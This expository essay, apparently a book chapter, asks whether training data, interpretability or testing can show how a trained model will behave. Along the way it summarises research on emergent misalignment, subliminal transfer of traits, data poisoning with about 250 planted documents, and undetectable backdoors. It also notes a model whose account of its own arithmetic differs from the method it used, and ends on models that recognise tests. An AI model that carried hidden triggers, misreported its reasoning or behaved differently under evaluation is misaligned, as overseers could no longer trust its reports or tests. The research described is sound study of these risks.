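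The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The answers stayed the same, but the wider effect disappeared. An inspector who checked only for flaws in the code would have rated the two datasets equally bad.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the finding. The researchers had GPT-4o write good and bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of it on each set. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on good advice didn't do this.

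The obviously wrong version of the bad advice was often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong version was full of plausible technical detail. Copies trained on the subtle version showed slightly more malicious behaviour on average. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because copies trained on the obvious version gave more absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent. Even so, how alarming the data looked poorly predicted how much harm they did.

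These experiments mostly used text that a model had written for them. When people had written the text, Wang and colleagues saw the broad effect only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. After a model had been trained on insecure code, training it on 200 harmless examples removed the effect completely. That helps developers, but it also means that a couple of hundred examples can change how a model behaves on subjects the examples don't mention.

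In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues went further and removed every visible trace of the trait from the training data. They instructed a model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another test, they had a malicious model write the numbers and removed any with sinister associations, but the copy trained on the rest still sometimes gave malicious answers.

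The effect largely vanished when the model that wrote the numbers and the model that learned from them started from different weights. Cloud's team explains this mathematically. Suppose two models start from the same weights, and the first model's weights then change very slightly. A small training step that makes the second model imitate the first's outputs, on any subject, can't move the second model's weights in the opposite direction and generally moves them in the same direction. So the numbers pass on the preference only to a model with the right starting weights. No one can detect this from a list of the training data, because the same numbers are harmless to one model and change the character of another.

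Some training data are dangerous because someone planted them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on ordinary text mixed with a few tampered documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 tampered documents were enough for every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data.

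Suppose a training set contains 250 million documents and 250 of them are planted. An inspector who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless thing to teach, and it isn't clear whether more complicated behaviour could be taught with as few documents or would survive the later stages of training. But reading a sample of the data is a weak defence against somebody who wants to hide something in it.

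### A model with nothing withheld

OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is about as open as a large language model gets. The institute published the training text, the code, the final weights and snapshots of the weights from during training. If people could tell how a model behaves from its training code and data, they should have been able to do so with OLMo 3.

Its makers tested it anyway. They gave it mathematics problems, coding tasks and harmful requests and counted the results, as a company with a secret model would. They also chose the training text by experiment, training many small models on different mixtures to see which did best. *DataDecide* (2025), an earlier project at the institute, tested this method on pairs drawn from 25 datasets. A ranking based on small models correctly picked the better dataset for a larger model about 80% of the time.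 That is useful to a developer with a limited budget, but it is still a prediction from measurements of other models.

The random seed can also affect how a model turns out. The makers of Pythia, an older family of open models, had published everything but trained only one model of each size, so nobody knew how typical those models were. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five sizes, with new seeds. Average accuracy barely changed from copy to copy, and larger models did better, as expected. But two of the ten models of the largest size were clear outliers, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

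The copies also disagreed often, even though their average scores were stable. The researchers compared two copies' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and each copy picks all of them equally often, chance gives 25% agreement, and a kappa of 0.5 means that the copies choose the same answer about 62% of the time. The copies seem to have reached similar scores while getting different questions wrong.

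The disagreement among small models may not carry over in full to the largest systems. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next token. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. Predictions of common words converged more reliably than predictions of rare ones. But few organisations could afford to train even two copies of a leading model just to compare them, and van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost.

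Openness still has advantages. Outsiders can search OLMo 3's training text for test questions to see whether the model might have memorised the answers. They can also train a smaller model without a particular type of document. The PolyPythias study was possible only because Pythia's makers had released the recipe.

### What developers can predict

The average accuracy of the Pythia models was predictable, and this is part of a much larger pattern. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

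loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. They put β at about 0.28, so doubling the data shrinks the last term by about 18%. Other researchers have since disputed the exact values, but the formula's general shape has held up well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

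Formulas like this are called scaling laws, and they are strong evidence against the idea that training is unpredictable in general. Knowing roughly what loss to expect helps a company decide whether to pay for an expensive training run. But the loss is an average over all the tokens in the text. If a model became very bad at predicting one token in every million, and its loss on that token rose by 10, the average would rise by only 0.00001, which nobody would notice. All three thermometer models have a training loss of exactly zero, so knowing the loss in advance wouldn't help anyone distinguish between them. OpenAI noted that some of GPT-4's abilities had been hard to predict. On one type of question, its earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

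### Guarantees from learning theory

Scaling laws are patterns that people have observed. Learning theory offers something closer to a proof. Suppose a training procedure has to choose its model from a finite set H, and the n training examples come independently from the same source as the future cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

error on future cases ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/2n)

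Here |H| is the number of models in the set, and error is the share of wrong answers. The proof starts with a single model chosen before seeing the data. The chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). With |H| models, the chance that this happens to at least one is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H|e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root. Because the result covers every model in H at once, it doesn't matter how training chose among them or which seed it used.

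The difficulty is the size of H. A model with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11,090. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is as follows.

| Number of weights | Added term |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 74 |

For the smallest model, this guarantee is useful. If the model makes no mistakes in training, then with 95% confidence it will be wrong in at most about 7% of future cases. For a model with a billion weights, the guarantee is that the error rate will be at most 7,400%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

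Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) that large networks can use all that freedom. They randomly relabeled a standard set of 50,000 small photographs and trained ordinary image networks on it. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, but they did no better than guessing on new photographs, because the labels had no relation to the images. With the true labels, the same kinds of network did well on new photographs.

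The same network, trained by the same procedure to a perfect training score, can therefore have a small error on new examples in one case and an enormous error in the other. Any bound on this error that depends only on what the network could learn must allow for the enormous one. A better bound must use some property of the particular weights that training found.

Researchers have since proved guarantees for models with far more weights than the old theory could handle. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2017) proved an upper limit of about 16% on the error of a network that distinguished two groups of handwritten digits, when its measured error was about 3%. Others have used compression. If someone can compress a trained network with a billion weights to 16,000 bits, using a method fixed in advance, it counts in the formula much like the model with 1,000 weights, and the added term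 falls back to about 0.07. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2024) used this approach to obtain the first non-empty bounds for large language models. The limits are usually well above the error found in tests, and those obtained by compression apply to the compressed model, which may be worse than the original.

All of these bounds still assume that future cases come from the same source as the training examples. In the thermometer example, the guarantee holds for all three models, and each will be right on every future day as long as both thermometers stay outside. A network compressed to a few thousand bits also needs this assumption, and the training code and data can't establish that the assumption will hold. To find out whether anyone plans to move a thermometer, one has to ask the people who look after them.

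## What can be learned by reading a trained model

The training code and data don't determine which model a run produces, but once the run is over there is only one set of weights, and the owner can read every number in it. If the thermometer model's weights are (0, 1), its owner can see that it ignores the first thermometer, and she knows without a test that it will fail if somebody moves the second one into a cold store. The owner of a language model can read all of its weights too, but there are billions of them, and just reading the list won't tell her what the model will do.

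### What there is to see

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. A tax form can therefore be opaque to a taxpayer but not to her accountant. A process is essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all those elements. Nobody lives long enough to do by hand the arithmetic a language model uses to produce one word, so that process looks essentially opaque to everyone, unless a much shorter description of it would be enough. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, hope to find such descriptions.

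Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three kinds.

| Kind | What a person knows | The owner of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The algorithm that the whole system follows | Mostly doesn't know it |
| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | Can read the code, but can't match it to a method she doesn't know |
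| Run | What happened in one execution, on one machine, with one input | Can record every number |

These can come apart. The engineers who traced a chatbot's varying answers to a busy server needed run transparency.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015) write in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* that programmers understand each step of a program, but a machine takes billions of steps, and the resulting behaviour isn't evident from the program. They imagine a lender whose model does very well on millions of small consumer loans. A refused customer asks what she should change before next year. An executive asks whether a model that works in Britain will work in Brazil. A data scientist asks what extra information would help. The lender can't answer any of these questions well, though understanding the model should make it possible to answer at least some of them.

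### A network that adds on a clock face

The best-known success involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition the numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and, without being given a method, learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

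Its method is easier to follow on a twelve-hour clock. Put each number on a circle, 30 degrees further round than the last. To add 10 and 5, add their angles, 300 and 150 degrees. The total is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. The network does this with sines and cosines, using identities from school trigonometry such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

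The network then gives each candidate answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. Because these scores are close, the network adds up the scores from several circles with different spacings. In this example, the second circle puts each number 150 degrees further round than the number before it.

| Candidate for 10 + 5 | Score on 30° circle | Score on 150° circle | Total |
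|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

No wrong answer now gets more than 1. The real network uses five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are respectively 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart, where a step is 1/113 of a turn. Because 113 is prime, no circle puts two numbers in the same place, so only the right answer can get the top score on all five. This proof is about as short as Euclid's, and Rice's theorem does not rule it out because it concerns one particular method.

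The proof is about the formula, so Nanda and colleagues still had to show that the network follows it. They found that the weights repeat in waves with exactly these spacings. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons (the numbers in its middle layer), 433 closely followed a single circle, and replacing all 433 with the formulas they seemed to compute left accuracy unchanged. The network performed much worse when any of the five circles was deleted from its output, but slightly better when everything else was deleted.

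This is strong evidence, but it isn't needed to establish whether the network adds correctly, since a computer can try all 12,769 pairs in moments. Reading the network did reveal progress that the test score did not show. The network first memorised its training examples. Then, from about the 1,400th pass through the data to the 9,400th, the circles formed while its error on new pairs hardly changed. That error collapsed only afterwards.

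### The same network, read three ways

A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks can learn a different method. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in the input counts. With ordinary attention, the networks seemed to add angles as Nanda's had. When the researchers fixed attention so that every position counted equally, the networks seemed to average the two points instead.

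On the twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 3, as does the point halfway between 2 and 4. For every pair that adds up to 6, the halfway point is on the line through 3 and 9. Each other sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which thin slice of the disc contains the halfway point, which is why the method is called "pizza".

Unlike the clock method, the pizza method has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. With 12 numbers, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the same halfway point, the centre, even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still hard to tell apart. The networks made up for this by using several circles. With only one of its circles, a pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three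 it got 91.4%. All the full networks that were compared got every sum right, so testing their answers couldn't have shown which method each one used.

Zhong and colleagues found that, by their strict criterion, only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. They left the other networks for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of this task.

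Even the split between clock and pizza is in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one trained network of each type from the collection Zhong's team had published. They looked at groups of neurons together, at the point where the two methods should first differ, and found the pizza's disc in both networks. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

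Part of this disagreement is about how finely to describe a method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm in different ways, much as Euclid's procedure has a subtraction form and a remainder form. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the answer is the number that all the groups have in common. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

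Whether a particular network adds angles or averages points is a question of fact, but two competent teams that could inspect every weight gave different answers. McCracken and colleagues describe a similar case with networks that combine permutations, in which one team reported a method and another, training under identical conditions, found a different one. A convincing account of how a network works can apparently pass several tests and still be wrong.

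### How language models do sums

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the method these models use by studying four of them, the largest with 70 billion weights. One of their examples is "226 − 68 =".

They first located the parts of the model that matter. They ran the model on 226 − 68, then swapped in the activity of one part from a run on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the swap made the right answer, 158, less likely and the other problem's answer, 38, more likely, that part was important. These parts form what researchers call a circuit. The circuit kept about 96% of the full model's performance when everything outside it was held at its average activity. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were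 enough.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the inputs lies in a certain range, or when both are odd. No neuron determines the answer alone, but their effects on the scores add up. In a made-up example with three rules, one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers below 165. Only 158 gets all three increases. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule, and they call the result a "bag of heuristics".

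The paper's title uses "algorithm" to mean a single general method of the kind children learn at school. In the strict sense, the model is still carrying out an algorithm, though an untidy one. The difference matters for trust because a general method can be proved correct for every sum. With a bag of rules, the model gets each sum right only if enough rules happen to support the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues measured the 96% figure only on problems the model already answered correctly, with numbers up to about 1,000 in their main model, so the circuit explains the model's correct answers but not its mistakes.

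*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) offers a rival account. It reports that three language models place numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and add by the clock method. One of them, GPT-J, was among the four models in which Nikankin's team had found the bag of rules. The two accounts may describe different aspects of the same computation. Nikankin's team had already said that earlier work on wave-like patterns captured part of a more complicated mechanism.

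In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Any ten consecutive whole numbers around the estimate, such as 88 to 97, include only one that ends in 5, so the two results together give 95.

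When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain such sums this way, but the trace showed that the model had used a different method. Asking a model to explain itself takes far less work than tracing its activity, so companies and customers will be tempted to rely on its explanation. This example suggests that the explanation may be plausible but describe a method the model didn't use.

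### Predicting what a model will do next

All of these studies judge a reading mainly by interfering with the network and checking that the damage is as expected. The executive who asks about Brazil instead wants a prediction about inputs that nobody has tried. Li and colleagues, whose 270 bracket-reading networks learned different rules from the same examples, tested whether looking inside a network could predict how it would handle such inputs.

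The researchers looked only at how each network handled familiar strings. A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where there have been more closing brackets than opening ones, such as the first symbol of ))((. In some networks, a unit called an attention head picked out exactly these positions, or exactly the others, on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds. The researchers guessed that a network with such a head would apply the nesting rule to strings of a new kind. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did, but about a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

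The training settings might have given the same information as the trained model with less work, so the researchers compared the two. On the scale below, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Basis for the prediction | New networks, settings seen before | New networks, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Reading the network was the worse option when the settings were familiar, but it was useful when someone had changed the training method, which is also when a developer most needs the information.

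The presence of a head didn't always mean that it helped the network follow the nesting rule. When the researchers disabled attention patterns, networks with one type of head followed the rule less, as expected. Networks with the more common type followed it more, so that type had been interfering with the rule its presence predicted. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair can be associated with a different response to painkillers, though no one claims that the hair causes it.

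Disabling the patterns also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for the usual way of checking an interpretation. Nanda's team could try every possible input, but checks on a language model cover only a sample, and a part that seems to have no effect on the sample may matter on other inputs.

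The study is limited to tasks with known rules, and its reported accuracy comes from comparing many networks whose behaviour on the new strings the researchers could measure. The same comparison isn't possible for a leading language model, because nobody has 180 copies of one. In a second experiment, with 79 small language models that turned statements into questions, a similar sign was right about 76% of the time.

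There is at least one comparable success in a commercial model, although for one narrow skill. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found parts of the model that track the number of characters since the last line break, and by examining them predicted a new failure in which certain symbols should interfere with those parts. Inserting the symbols did disrupt the model's estimate of where the line should end.

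It is harder to say how much of a large model such methods explain. Lindsey's team reported in 2025 that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were successes. The traces also come from a stand-in network that only approximates the original. This network is built from "features", patterns of activity that people can label. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) extracted features from the same language model twice, changing only the extraction tool's random seed, and about 30% of the features matched. That year, a team at Google DeepMind found that features did worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests, and gave work on features lower priority.

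Even better tools would miss some faults. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that someone who trains some simple kinds of network and secretly controls the random numbers used in training can plant a fault that no feasible inspection of the weights will find. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

### Should important models be simple enough to read?

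In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read from the start, instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. If an explanation agreed with the model in every case, it could replace the model. When the original model is still needed, its explanation must therefore sometimes be wrong, and a person who receives a wrong explanation has no way of knowing.

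Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that readable models are often about as accurate as others when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of convictions. American courts have used a secret commercial formula called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will commit another crime. Rudin and her colleagues obtained similar accuracy with three rules, which predict a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. A defendant can check whether the court has her facts right, and anyone who objects to using a person's sex can see that the first rule uses it.

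Reading a trained model can reveal problems that tests can miss. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This pattern in the data was real, presumably because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma might lose the treatment that had kept them alive. More tests on records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor reading the model could see at once that something was wrong.

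Rudin's argument is strongest for this sort of data. Nobody has reduced reading an X-ray or translating a contract to three rules. A readable procedure can still be a bad one, as the Robodebt scheme was, but because it was readable, its victims' lawyers could say exactly what was wrong with it.

Lipton doubts that "interpretable" has a single meaning. It may mean that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, that they can say what each part means, or that mathematicians can prove things about the training procedure. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Each term in a formula with ten thousand terms has a meaning, but nobody can keep the whole formula in mind, and a small neural network may be easier to work through.

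A weight that is easy to read can also mislead a reader who takes it at face value. Lipton mentions that in a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on what else the model includes. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had the vaccine. Among the old, 20% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, 4% of the vaccinated and 6% of the unvaccinated do. The vaccine cuts the risk by a third in both groups. But when the groups are combined, 16.8% of vaccinated people and 10.8% of unvaccinated people catch flu, so a model that doesn't include age will give vaccination a weight that suggests the vaccine is harmful.

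Lipton questions what it means to trust a model. If it only means expecting the model to be accurate, then a good enough record should be sufficient, as reliabilist philosophers might say, and there would be no need to look inside. Lipton suggests that people often want something else, such as confidence that the model will still work when conditions change, or that it fails only where a person would fail too. He also points out that human decision-makers have none of the three kinds of transparency he describes.

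### The link to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan makes a more basic challenge in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She argues that when scientists can't learn about the world from a model, the reason is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than the model's opacity.

She compares two opaque image models. One classifies photographs of skin lesions. Doctors have long known that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the model builds on a connection that other research supports. The other is meant to tell from a photograph of someone's face whether the person is gay. Little independent evidence connects facial appearance to sexual orientation, and the model may be picking up how people style themselves for dating sites. Although the models are about equally opaque, only the first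 can currently help people understand something.

Sullivan seems right that seeing how a model works is not enough. The weights in the pneumonia model show that asthma lowers the score, but only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can tell why that is dangerous.

Evidence about the world is not enough either. Research on moles supports a skin model's scores only if the model bases them on the mole rather than on a doctor's ink marks. Someone has to examine the model to find out which it uses, but they don't have to read its weights. They could add ink to a photograph of a harmless mole and see whether the score rises.

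### What people do with a clear view

Everyone in this dispute assumes that people who can see how a model works will use that knowledge. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, which multiplied either two or eight facts about each apartment by fixed numbers and added the results. Some participants saw those numbers, and others saw only the model's estimate.

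People who saw how the two-fact model worked were better at predicting its estimates, so they had understood it, but they were no better at using those estimates. The researchers also included an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added a large sum for every bathroom. People who could see the model adding this sum corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't.

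The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. When they added a message in a later experiment pointing out the strange combination of rooms, the disadvantage largely went away. The participants were ordinary people doing a short task online, and an engineer with a week to examine a model might do much better. But a loan officer with forty applications to review in a morning is probably more like the participants than the engineer.

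## What testing can establish

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main effect only in 1971. Until then, doctors who prescribed it did not know how it worked, but they had good reason to rely on its record. People can rely on a trained model in the same way, without reading its weights, if it has been right often enough.

An algorithm's past record is evidence of how it will perform only if future cases resemble the earlier ones, somebody noticed any failures, and the algorithm in use is the same one that produced the record. If all three conditions hold, simple arithmetic shows how strong the evidence is.

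### Counting clean trials

Suppose a hospital tries an X-ray model on 300 new cases and every answer is right. If the model fails on a share p of all cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1% of cases would have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of getting all 300 right. A worse model would have a smaller chance.

The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record satisfies

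n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, we can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

If one of 300 trials produces an error, the hospital can rule out only error rates above about 1.6%. It would need roughly 470 trials with one error to bring that limit back down to 1%.

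This rule doesn't depend on the number of weights in the model. The learning-theory guarantees described earlier had to cover every model that training might have produced, whereas this rule covers one finished model, tested on cases that played no part in making it. Developers lose this advantage if they use the same cases to choose a model. Suppose twenty versions each fail on 1% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets through the 300 cases without an error, and the company will want to sell that version even though it is no more reliable than the others.

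The cases also have to be independent. Ten X-rays from each of 30 patients provide less evidence than 300 X-rays from different people, because a model that can read one image of a patient can probably read the other nine. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) discusses this problem in cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly set aside part of their data, train on the rest and test on the part they set aside. Scores can be too high if developers don't account for connections between cases. A faulty automatic checker also inflates scores by counting some wrong answers as correct.

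### One failure in a billion flights

Some uses require failure rates too low for any feasible test to establish. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, engineers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

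Engineers can't avoid lengthy testing by fixing bugs as they find them and projecting the improvement forward, because bugs that rarely cause failures take a long time to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

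Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that when failures are this rare, no experiment can confirm that they are unrelated.

The argument depends on how often the system handles an input. If it handles one a day and testers can try ten a second, they could show in about 16 months that it meets the same standard. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would be no faster than normal use.

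Aircraft software may still be that safe, but Butler and Finelli argue that test results can't show it. Flights in service eventually add evidence. If a fleet flies 30 million hours in a year without a software failure, that supports a failure rate below one in ten million hours, but the passengers on those flights had to trust the software before that evidence existed.

Other specialists in software safety largely agree. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software, but another part notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

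### Two kinds of 99%

Encryption software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long. It usually finds them with the Miller–Rabin test, a procedure that makes random choices and is sometimes wrong.

To test 91, the program picks a whole number a from 1 to 90 at random, raises it to the power 45 (half of 90) and takes the remainder after dividing by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. With a = 2 it is 57, so 91 is not prime. With a = 10 it is 90, so 91 wrongly passes. Of the 90 possible choices, 18 lead to this mistake. (For some numbers, the test also has to check lower powers.)

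Prime numbers always pass the test. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that for any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible choices let it pass. If the program makes k independent random choices, the chance that such a number passes every time is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a trillion for 20 choices.

This limit applies to each number separately, even the hardest ones, because the chance comes from the program's own random choices. An image classifier's 99% accuracy sets no such limit for each image. If it makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, they may be scattered at random, or they may include every member of a group that makes up 1% of the cases. Repeating the Miller–Rabin test with new random choices can catch an earlier mistake, but rerunning a classifier that makes no random choices will usually just repeat its wrong answer.

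In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested IBM's software for classifying faces as male or female on their set of photographs. It misclassified 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Testers can apply the rule of three to each group, but only with that group's own trials. If the hospital's 300 clean cases include three children, those three cases rule out only failure rates above 63% for children.

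Even the Miller–Rabin guarantee holds only if nobody can predict which numbers the program will choose for its checks. In 2018 Martin Albrecht and colleagues examined widely used software libraries and found that some made these choices predictably. For several of those libraries, they could construct numbers that weren't prime but always passed the test. These failures are consistent with the theorem, because the programs did not meet its conditions.

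### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A common measure of such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

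Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where it scored 0.63. They also counted alerts at a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. It was right for about 80% of stays. Because sepsis was rare, a rule of never raising an alert would have been right for 93%, so judging by accuracy alone would have favored a rule that detects no cases.

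Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first.

Other studies of the original model reached different results. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed staff the model's warnings for some patients and not for others. Patients whose warnings were shown typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. But Michigan researchers re-examined the model in 2024 and found that it did about as well as guessing when they counted only the scores it gave before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis. Part of its earlier success had probably come from records of what doctors were already doing.

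These results don't necessarily contradict each other. A warning may help a busy emergency department act faster on a patient who is already visibly ill, but be no use for spotting sepsis on a ward before anyone suspects it. Epic's figures didn't measure early detection, so hospitals that read them as evidence of it were mistaken.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts later behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

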